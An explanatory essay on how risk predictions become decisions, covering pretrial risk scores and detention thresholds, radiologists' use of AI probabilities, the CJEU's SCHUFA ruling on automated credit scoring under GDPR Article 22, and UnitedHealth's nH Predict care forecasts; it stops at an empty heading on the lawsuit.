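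The scoring software attaches the local matrix and puts the score and the recommendation in a single report. A judge who reads them together could easily assume that both come from the same research.

### What a detention threshold accepts

APPR advises that no cell in the matrix should recommend detention, but judges can still order it, and some courts use scores to decide whom to detain. In the UVA Law podcast *The High Cost of Pretrial Detention*, the economist Megan Stevenson describes a common way of turning scores into decisions, in which low-risk people go home, moderate-risk people get cash bail or electronic monitoring, and high-risk people stay in jail.

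Suppose a court detains everyone in one cell of the matrix for 30 days, and 10% of them would otherwise be arrested for a violent crime in that time. For every ten people, the court imposes 300 days of detention and prevents one arrest. The number of days needed to prevent one arrest is higher if detention only postpones some crimes, or if people lose their jobs while in jail and are more likely to offend afterwards. But police don't catch everyone. If only half of violent crimes led to an arrest, 300 days of detention would prevent two crimes.

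The 10% risk also has to cover the same 30 days as the detention. The PSA's predictions cover the time a person spends on release before trial, which may be much longer. If the wait is six months and the risk is spread evenly over it, holding people for the first 30 days prevents only a sixth of the expected arrests. The court then imposes 1,800 days of detention for each arrest it prevents, instead of 300. Anyone who sets a threshold without specifying a time period could misjudge this number by a factor of six.

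The formula for statins also works here, because everyone in a matrix cell marked for detention is held, whether or not they would have committed a crime. Let $T$ be the number of days a court holds each person, $p$ the chance that this prevents a crime, and $V$ the number of days in jail that would be as bad as being the victim of that crime. If those are the only harms that matter, detention is worthwhile when $p > T/V$.

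For a 30-day detention, this gives the following thresholds:

| Being the victim is as bad as | Hold someone for 30 days if the chance of preventing the crime is above |
|---|---|
| 1,200 days in jail | 2.5% |
| 300 days | 10% |
| 60 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 100% |

A court with a 10% threshold therefore acts as if one violent crime were as bad as 300 days in jail. Whether that is reasonable depends on how people compare the two harms, which hardly anyone had asked them about until recently.

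### How people compare jail with crime

American law doesn't provide the number. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed pretrial detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty, but it didn't explain how to weigh them. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and the law professor Sandra Mayson write that they know of no statute or court that has set a numerical risk threshold over a defined period.

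Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), therefore ran an online survey comparing time in jail with being the victim of a burglary, robbery or serious assault. People first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime, so that both would be fresh in their minds. They then made a series of choices, such as between a month in jail and a burglary. If they chose the month, the next question raised it to a year. Finally, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime.

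The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and Stevenson's article in The Appeal, adds that nearly a third of respondents had been in jail themselves or had a loved one who had. About another third had a similar connection to a crime victim. Both groups gave almost the same median answers as everyone else, so unfamiliarity with jail or crime probably doesn't explain the results.

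By these answers, holding someone for a month is worthwhile only if it prevents one serious assault, ten robberies or 30 burglaries. Courts can't predict crime that well. In a validation study of COMPAS, another widely used tool, only 2.5% of the people in the highest risk group were arrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to hold 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. If each arrest represents one serious assault, detaining them does 40 times as much harm as it prevents.

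On any given day, American jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial. Many are there because they can't afford bail, and some because a judge thought they would flee, so we can't infer judges' threshold for danger from the total. But Stevenson and Mayson argue that many must be there because someone thought them dangerous, and the survey's threshold would justify holding very few people for that reason. They suspect that judges, lawmakers and the public care less about the suffering of people under arrest than about that of possible victims.

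Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to imagine both harms happening to themselves. Stevenson explains in the podcast that if they had asked about "George" going to jail and "Maria" suffering a burglary, people would have assumed that George had done something wrong and cared less about him. Someone who thinks an arrested person's welfare should count for less will object that this wording assumes it counts equally. Stevenson and Mayson reply that the law presumes innocence and forbids punishment before trial, though they concede that the opposite intuition is strong.

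If we accept the objection and count a day in jail half as much when the person is under arrest, the threshold for detaining them for a month to prevent a serious assault falls from 100% to 50%. To justify detaining the 2.5% group, a day would have to count one-fortieth as much. Few people would defend that ratio openly, so the survey's main finding doesn't depend on its exact numbers.

A bigger gap is that the survey left out murder, rape and domestic violence. Stevenson and Mayson thought the method would work badly for these, because nearly everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered. But many judges fear rare, terrible crimes most. If a murder counted as equal to 30 years in jail, detaining someone for a month would be worthwhile at a murder risk of about 0.3% over that month. It may not be possible to identify people with that risk, and a score for violent arrests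 in general wouldn't do it, because it counts a murder and a bar fight as the same event.

### The menu that one predictor offers

A better predictor would prevent more crime for each day of detention. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated how much better a machine-learning model could do than judges. Their main data came from New York City, where judges were legally supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so "crime" in their headline figures means failing to appear.

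Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if the judge had released them. To estimate this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The extra people a lenient judge releases therefore show how some of the people a strict judge jails would have behaved.

They found that ranking people by predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could cut jailing by up to 41.9% without any increase in crime. Suppose that judges jail 300 of every 1,000 people and 100 of those they release fail to appear. These starting figures are invented, but the percentage changes are the study's:

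| Policy | People jailed | Failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges decide | 300 | 100 |
| Model, with the same jailing rate | 300 | 75 |
| Model, with the same failure rate | 174 | 100 |

Both policies that use the model look better than the judges' decisions, but its predictions don't determine which policy to choose. Keeping the jailing rate the same means jailing 126 more people than the other policy would to prevent 25 more failures to appear, or about five more people jailed for each failure prevented. Someone might accept that tradeoff to prevent a violent crime but not a missed hearing. Many other policies fall between these two, and some jail even fewer people and accept more failures.

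Courts could therefore use the same predictor to jail many fewer people or just as many as before. Advocates who cite only the fall in crime or only the fall in jailing have already chosen a tradeoff between the two. The estimates also come from simulations that assume courts follow the ranking, which judges are not required to do.

### Kentucky's judges

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk, though judges could override it. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson studied more than a million cases from before and after the change. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released rose only a little, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

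Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that white defendants gained more than Black defendants from the new default, partly because judges in counties with larger white populations followed it more often. Individual judges were also more likely to override it for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for regional trends. The two results are compatible because Albright studied the first bail decision rather than detention, and some people who receive money bail can pay it.

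The Kentucky law changed the default threshold but left judges free to use their own. Its effects on release depended on how often judges departed from the default, which lawmakers could not have predicted from the score's accuracy.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County provides better evidence about the score itself, because researchers there randomised whether the judge received the PSA report at a person's first hearing. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from 1,891 cases. The report combined the scores with a local formula, so its recommendation also reflected the county's resources and its tolerance for the risk of misbehaviour.

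| Decision and recommendation | Judge without the report | Judge with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, formula chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, formula chose a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Judges agreed with the formula in about 76% of cases when they had the report and 70% when they didn't. They set cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases either way, so the report seems to have slightly changed who got cash bail, but not how often judges set it. The formula was harsher, recommending cash bail in more than a third of cases.

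Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the report improved the decisions. They counted two errors: giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested, and setting cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second error directly. But because reports were assigned at random, the cases with and without one should include the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. If judges with the report gave signature bonds to a smaller share of these people, they must have set needless cash bail for a correspondingly larger share. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in errors between the two groups, but not the total in either.

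The report did not significantly change how often judges were wrong. No court had let the formula decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its error rate. The formula's error rate was significantly higher than the judges' for missed court dates and violent crime, whether or not the judges had seen the report, mainly because it recommended needless cash bail more often. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

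An error rate counts both kinds of error equally, so by that standard a judge should set cash bail only for someone who is more likely than not to miss court or offend. Very few people are that likely to commit a violent crime, so a harsh rule will almost always have a worse error rate than a lenient one.

In 195 cases, a judge without the report chose a signature bond and the formula would have chosen cash bail. If, for illustration, 20% of these people went on to miss court, the formula would have corrected 39 errors and made 156 new ones. It looks far worse than the judge if the errors count equally. But for someone who thinks a missed court date is five times as bad as needless cash bail, the 39 corrections count as 195, which outweighs the 156 new errors, and the formula looks better. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out more generally that the ranking depends on the weights, and their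 method lets readers test different ones.

The analysis also leaves out whether cash bail would have prevented anything. Some people would miss court either way, and some pay the bail and go home, just as they would have after signing a bond. Setting cash bail for a person who would have offended therefore counts as a correct decision even if it made no difference.

### The case for discretion, and the reply

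Defenders of judicial discretion point out that a score can use only the facts in its formula. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* explains that judges also consider the lawyers' arguments and the person's circumstances. A man who missed three court dates might have been in hospital each time, and his lawyer can tell the judge this. Judges can also consider that detention harms some people more than others. A single parent might lose custody of a child after a week in jail, and the matrix does not account for that. APPR's *Promoting Success* accordingly calls the matrix a guideline and leaves the final decision to judges.

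The Dane County results give this view some support, since judges were more lenient than the formula and made fewer errors when both kinds of error counted equally. The results don't show how well judges combined the report with what they already knew. Researchers have measured this ability more directly in radiologists.

Critics of discretion reply that it also lets in inconsistency and prejudice. Mullainathan, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, points to evidence that different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and that the same judge varies from day to day. Judges release many people with high predicted risk while jailing others with low predicted risk, which no risk threshold could justify if those predictions are right. Albright's finding that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants is a particular problem for defenders of discretion, because good arguments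 from lawyers wouldn't obviously explain the disparity.

Kleinberg's simulation and the Dane County trial tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether an algorithm would do better than judges. Kleinberg and colleagues used a more complex model and compared it with judges at the same jailing rate. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail far more often than the judges set it, so its higher error rate may come from the local threshold rather than the score. A fairer test would raise the formula's threshold until it recommended cash bail in a quarter of cases, then compare the errors again.

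A judge might override a recommendation to correct the prediction, for example because the score leaves out a defendant's hospital visits, or might apply a different threshold because they worry more than their colleagues about crime. In the second case, people with the same risk will go home or stay in jail depending on the judge. Courts could distinguish the two kinds of override by asking judges to record their reason. Mayson and Stevenson want legislators to go further and specify what probability of what harm, over what period, justifies jail. Judges would still have to estimate each person's risk but would no longer set the threshold.

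## Radiologists given AI probabilities

Researchers who ran an experiment with radiologists asked every participant for both a probability and a decision, so, unlike the courts, they could separate disagreements about the forecast from differences in threshold. They told participants to follow the usual standard of care but didn't say how likely a disease had to be to justify acting. Each radiologist therefore applied a personal threshold, probably without ever having expressed it as a number.

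For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

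The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's history, such as the doctor's notes and lab results, which gave four conditions. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, and it used only the image.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 cases each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The other 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

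Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used a panel of five experienced chest specialists as their standard. A finding counted as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

### Why an accurate AI did not help

The AI distinguished patients with these findings from patients without them better than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. The gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict (1 for present, 0 for absent) averaged 0.226 with the X-ray alone. Adding the AI's probabilities increased the gap by 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Adding the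 patient's history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%.

The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors, which they estimate with a model of how radiologists combine evidence:

$$\text{log-odds with the AI} = d \times \text{own log-odds} + b \times \text{log of the AI's factor}$$

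The AI's factor is the number by which its answer should multiply the odds. Under Bayes' rule, the weight on the AI ($b$) and the weight on the radiologist's own opinion ($d$) are both 1, and the factor includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The estimates were 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own opinion.

Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 20%, and a calibrated AI puts it at 2%. If the two estimates came from unrelated evidence, the correct combined estimate would be about 3%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist lowers the estimate only to 14%.

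Their other error was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, when both come from the same X-ray. Suppose the radiologist thinks a patient has a 60% chance of the finding and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is twice the average rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence moves up, to 64% under the estimated weights. But if the AI usually gives a much higher number when a radiologist sees something this suspicious, 30% is evidence against the finding, and the radiologist should have moved down.

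The researchers estimate that treating the evidence as independent would lead radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's probability increased the average error by 0.042. In another 25%, where radiologists would move in the right direction without going too far, it reduced the error by 0.095. In the rest, where they might overshoot, it increased the error by 0.032, so the effects roughly cancel out overall.

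Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI could not do harm by itself, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction. The evidence for underweighting is also weaker. After the researchers corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for miscalibration, the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap in evidence still fitted best.

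### Reading a trade-off from choices

A follow-up threshold of 20% implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but radiologists don't always apply a single threshold. The same radiologist might recommend follow-up for one patient at 25% and not for another at 30%.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore fitted a curve showing how often each radiologist recommended follow-up at each reported probability. A radiologist's threshold is the reported probability at which their curve crosses 50%. For example, a radiologist might recommend follow-up for a fifth of the patients they gave a 20% probability, half of those they gave 33% and four-fifths of those they gave 50%. This radiologist's threshold is 33%, so they treat a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm.

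That is also the median estimate for the two main findings. The table converts the published cost ratios into thresholds:

| Estimate | Recommends follow-up above | Implied trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 13% | A miss is 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Lower quartile | 21% | A miss is 3.7 times as bad |
| Median | 33% | A miss is twice as bad |
| Upper quartile | 56% | A false alarm is 1.3 times as bad as a miss |
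| Highest | 85% | A false alarm is 5.8 times as bad |

The lowest and highest rows show values after the researchers moved the most extreme estimates closer to the rest. Each estimate is for one radiologist and one finding, so some of the spread may reflect differences between the two findings. Across all the findings in the study, including many narrower ones, the median threshold was about 60%. A higher threshold could be reasonable for findings that are less harmful to miss.

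Radiologists' thresholds for recommending follow-up still vary widely. If two radiologists agreed that a patient had a 40% chance of disease, one with a threshold at the lower quartile would recommend follow-up, while one with a threshold at the upper quartile would not.

These numbers are less solid than the ones on accuracy. No patient's care depended on the answers, and the bonus that some participants could earn rewarded accurate probabilities, not good recommendations. The interface showed the follow-up question only when the reported probability was above 10%, so it could not detect a lower threshold. The slider also labeled 50% to 70% as "possible". A radiologist who calls a 20% chance "possible" might have put the slider in that range, which would make their calculated threshold too high.

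The researchers' main recommendation is that a hospital should usually give a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and seldom to a radiologist who can see the AI's answer. This recommendation also depends on the inferred trade-offs, because the researchers compared the options using the weights on misses and false alarms that they took from the radiologists' choices. It depends too on the dollar cost assigned to a miss, which a hospital adopting the policy would have to choose. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100, but radiologists should be involved in about half of cases if the cost is high enough.

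### Wrong probabilities and unstated trade-offs

An unexpected recommendation can come from a mistaken probability or an unusual trade-off, and the recommendation alone doesn't show which. Suppose a patient has a 15% chance of disease. One radiologist correctly believes this and thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so their threshold is 10%. A colleague has a threshold of 33% but wrongly believes the chance is 40%. Both recommend follow-up. Feedback on accuracy would change only the colleague's decision. If the hospital instead required a probability above 33%, the first radiologist would stop recommending follow-up, but the colleague would continue because they still believe the chance is 40%.

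Common measures of performance don't separate the two problems. Radiologists' recommendations matched the panel's verdict 73% of the time, but a radiologist with perfect probabilities and a threshold of 20% would also often disagree with the panel, because the panel's verdict uses a cut-off of 50%. The radiologists recommended follow-up in 31% of cases, about twice as often as the panel found the condition in the full set of patients. Many of the "wrong" recommendations were therefore false alarms, which most of these radiologists seem to have thought less serious than misses.

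Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data using only the reported probabilities, not the follow-up decisions. He counted an assessment as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the panel's. Across 15 findings, accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Most of these findings are rare, so someone who marked every finding absent would probably have scored about 94%, while missing every sick patient.

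Martin also found that, among radiologists who were equally accurate without the AI, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from using it. This suggests that teaching radiologists how far to trust themselves might help them use an AI, but he stresses that the result is only an association, and it was not statistically significant in some of his alternative analyses.

Another remedy for wrong probabilities is to have software combine the radiologist's opinion with the AI's. In the chest X-ray data, a statistical formula that combined their probabilities did better than the AI alone. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested several ways of using an AI with four radiologists. Every method improved performance, and the one that combined both opinions did best.

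Neither remedy would help with an unstated trade-off, because even a radiologist with perfect probabilities has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. A hospital could show its radiologists the ratios of false alarms to misses implied by their past recommendations, which would probably surprise many of them, and ask whether they intended those ratios.

Skill makes the two problems even harder to separate. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) estimated that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions about whether to diagnose pneumonia. SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of them work, reports that the data covered more than 4 million potential cases and that skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. The radiologists seemed to treat a miss as worse than a false alarm,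 and the less skilled ones sensibly diagnosed pneumonia more readily.

A radiologist who is worse at telling who is sick can look far more cautious than a colleague with the same values. Suppose 25 of 100 patients are sick, and two radiologists both think a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so they follow up anyone whose chance of being sick is above 20%. One can tell exactly who is sick and follows up 25 patients. The other can't tell the patients apart, so gives each a 25% chance and follows up all 100.

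If a manager told the second radiologist to follow up only 25 patients, the radiologist would be choosing at random and would make about 19 misses and 19 false alarms. If each miss counts as four false alarms, the total harm would be about 94, compared with 75 for following up everyone. Chan and colleagues similarly found that policies that improve skill outperform uniform guidelines.

### A probability, a flag or a recommendation

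The designers of a medical AI can leave the threshold to the clinician or build it into what the clinician sees:

| What the clinician sees | What the designers have settled | What the clinician still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | What counts as the finding | How far to trust the number, and when to act |
| A flag | Also the threshold for raising it | Whether to act on the flag |
| A recommended action | Also how to weigh benefits against harms | Whether to go along with it |

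Giving clinicians a probability leaves the most judgment to them, and it may not change their decisions much. In a 2026 study, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, radiologists read 258 cases alone and then again with the AI's estimate of how likely each lesion was to be cancer. Their own scores ranked the cases slightly better the second time, but the accuracy of their recall decisions did not change significantly. This can happen because a revised score changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold for recall.

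Showing clinicians the same AI output doesn't make them agree. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), agreement among six radiologists was 0.584 without the AI and 0.573 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Is a score enough?* warns that a score alone doesn't determine what action to take. Some radiologists may think a score of 2 or 3 warrants a biopsy while others don't, and without guidance they will each make up their own rule.

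A flag turns a probability into a decision rule, but its threshold may have been chosen for another purpose. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) showed radiologists both a likelihood and a flag that marked each finding as present or absent. The flag's cut-off was 0.6, which the model's operators had chosen for helping radiologists label images to train AI. Used for diagnosis, that cut-off implies that a false alarm is 1.5 times as bad as a miss. If a radiologist's own threshold was 33% and a patient had a 50% chance of disease, the flag alone would still read "absent".

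Recommendations seem to influence clinicians more strongly than probabilities do. In a 2026 study of ear disease, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who disagreed with the AI's diagnosis switched to it 79% of the time. Switching corrected 384 initial errors and replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. But a tool that names only the most likely disease treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a clinician who switches to its answer may drop a less likely diagnosis that would be dangerous to miss.

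A recommended dose also includes a judgement about side effects. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors in a simulated ward prescribed very different doses when given the same information, and they changed 46% of their prescriptions after seeing the AI's suggestion. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025) reports that among nine people choosing radiation doses for lung cancer, some never changed a dose after seeing the AI's recommendation and at least one changed every dose.

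These studies used different tools for different tasks, so we can't tell from them which format is best. Some clinicians prefer a recommendation. In a survey of primary care providers, *Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening* (2025), the most popular format was a recommended time until the next screening, which 52% chose for colonoscopy and 39% for mammograms. Choosing between two years and five requires deciding how many extra colonoscopies are worth doing to catch one cancer earlier, and providers who prefer this format leave that decision to the tool's designers.

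Any visible output can also affect a clinician's threshold by changing the consequences of disagreeing with it. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025) describes an online experiment about lung scans in which 48% of participants would follow the advice of a radiologist who rated the scan as less concerning than the AI did, compared with 63% to 65% in the other groups. A radiologist who expects this reaction may recommend more tests even if the AI has not changed their opinion of the patient.

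### The case for leaving the trade-off to the radiologist

The best reason to leave the trade-off to an expert is that the stakes differ between patients. A false alarm on today's X-ray does almost no harm if the patient is already booked for a detailed scan tomorrow, and finding a disease may do little good if the patient is too frail for any treatment. A fixed threshold would not account for these differences. Patients' histories made the radiologists' probabilities more accurate, and a history can also show how much a mistake would matter.

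Differences between patients can't explain most of the spread in radiologists' thresholds in the chest X-ray experiment, because the researchers assigned cases largely at random. Neither the patient nor the hospital knows the threshold of the radiologist who reads the X-ray. A hospital could set a default threshold for each finding and let radiologists depart from it if they give a reason.

The findings on skill are a good argument against telling every radiologist to diagnose the same share of patients, but not a strong objection to a shared threshold for the probability of disease. Under a shared threshold, the less skilled radiologist in the invented example would still follow up all 100 patients. The threshold would work as intended only if radiologists' probabilities were calibrated, so a hospital would need to check that first.

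## When a credit score or a care forecast is treated as the decision

The radiologists gave an AI's probabilities much less weight than their own opinions. In other settings, people may follow a prediction so closely that it determines the outcome, even though its maker says that someone else decides. The EU's highest court rejected this defence from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. The American health insurer UnitedHealth makes a similar argument about nH Predict, software that forecasts how long patients will need care after they leave hospital.

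### SCHUFA's defence

SCHUFA sells its scores to lenders. It calculates a score by placing a person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as the group did. Someone still has to decide what score is good enough for a loan.

Suppose a lender earns €600 when a customer repays a loan and loses €6,000 when the customer defaults. By the cost-loss rule, it should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 600/6,600, or about 9%. A lender that charges more and earns €1,200 on a repaid loan, with the same loss on a default, should refuse only above about 17%. An applicant with a 12% chance of default should therefore get a loan from the second lender but not the first. These figures leave out the harm a refusal does to the applicant, which a lender that cares only about profit would ignore.

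The case began when a lender turned down a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete some she said were wrong. The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) recounts that SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

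The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be a decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU reads this as a ban, which applies even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

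- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions.

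If only the bank made a decision, as SCHUFA argued, none of these duties would apply to SCHUFA.

### How the court reached its answer

The ruling of 7 December 2023 was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The court had to establish that there was a decision, that it was solely automated, and that it affected the person seriously enough.

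The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its introductory text says that the word may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU concluded that the term is broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will pay.

Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The court applied the automation requirement to that calculation rather than to what happened at the bank, so it didn't matter whether a bank employee read the score before refusing the loan.

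The CJEU concluded that a credit score significantly affects the applicant because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score is too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court then warned that if it treated the score as only preparation for the bank's decision, an applicant would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The bank might owe her an explanation, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score. SCHUFA would also escape the ban and its safeguards, although its score largely determined the outcome.

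The gap could be even wider if a bank paid an employee to sign off on every refusal based on the score. The bank could then argue that its own decision was not solely automated, and on SCHUFA's reading, Article 22 might apply to neither company.

### What the ruling left open

Under the CJEU's ruling, credit scoring that counts as a decision is still lawful if one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a German law on scoring could provide an exception, but doubted that this law was compatible with EU rules, because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that SCHUFA would be breaking the ban if the law was incompatible.

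A national law that authorises such decisions must require appropriate statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low and guard against discrimination. It must also let people obtain human intervention and challenge the result. These requirements mostly concern good prediction and a fair hearing, so a scoring company could meet all of them without anyone asking why the lender's cut-off was 9% and not 17%.

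One objection to the ruling is that it makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers behave. The same calculation might be a decision when one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but not when another bank weighs the score against savings and salary. The CJEU also didn't set a threshold for "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases was enough, but it's unclear whether refusal in 60% of cases would be.

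However, SCHUFA knows what its scores are for and is the only party that can explain them. The court's approach also has the advantage of being based on what happens to applicants. A contract can assign the decision to the bank, but that is weak evidence of who decides if the bank never departs from the score.

### A right to an explanation

An Austrian case tested how much a person can find out about an automated credit check. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of a check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, and the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

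The court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company responsible must describe the "procedure and principles" it used, so that people can understand which of their data went into the result (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). A company can no longer settle the matter by claiming a trade secret, as SCHUFA tried to do with OQ. It must disclose the claimed secret to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025).

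An explanation of the prediction may not be enough for this customer. She could learn exactly how her age or address affected her score and still not understand why the phone company refused her despite a good score. She would also need to know what score the company required, and she could challenge that requirement properly only if she knew the reason for it.

A phone contract and a loan have different stakes, so they need different cut-offs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the phone company would earn €60 from a customer who pays and lose €120 on one who doesn't. It should then refuse only people whose chance of not paying is above 33%. If it used the 9% cut-off from the loan example, it would be treating an unpaid contract as ten times as bad as losing a good customer, when it is only twice as bad. A company that buys a score together with a suggested cut-off could easily make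 this mistake.

### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Businesses that support the change say it clarifies when automation is allowed. The change would not in itself reverse the SCHUFA ruling, since a score could still be a decision, but it would probably make more automated decisions lawful.

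The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have dropped the proposed change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their first compromise text appeared to remove the change. The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Neither White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists Article 22 among the changes in that position, which suggests that the governments still want to keep the article as it is.

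The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position, which Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects in February. The two institutions will then negotiate a final text. Until they agree on one, the current Article 22 and the CJEU's reading of it remain in force.

### nH Predict and the staff targets

nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The software compares a patient with millions of earlier patients, using facts such as age, diagnosis and physical function, and forecasts how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility. UnitedHealth has used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers cover mainly older Americans in return for a fixed government payment per member. The insurer therefore makes less money for each extra day of care it pays for.

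Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated naviHealth using internal documents and interviews with former employees. In November 2023, they reported that the company's target for its case managers that year was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, compared with 3% the year before. Former employees said staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

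One percent of a 17-day forecast is about four hours. No one can predict a frail patient's recovery that precisely, so if managers applied the target to each patient, staff could meet it only by ending payment on roughly the predicted day.

The target would be less strict if it applied to the average of many patients, because some could stay longer while others left early. If the forecasts are right on average, a large enough group will meet the target even when every patient gets exactly the care they need. But suppose individual needs vary around a 17-day average with a standard deviation of 6 days. A case manager with 20 patients who gave each one the right amount of care would come within 1% of that average only about one time in ten. With 1,000 patients, the chance would be about 63%. A target that is reasonable for a whole region can therefore put pressure on an individual employee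 to cut care short.

### What the lawsuit alleges

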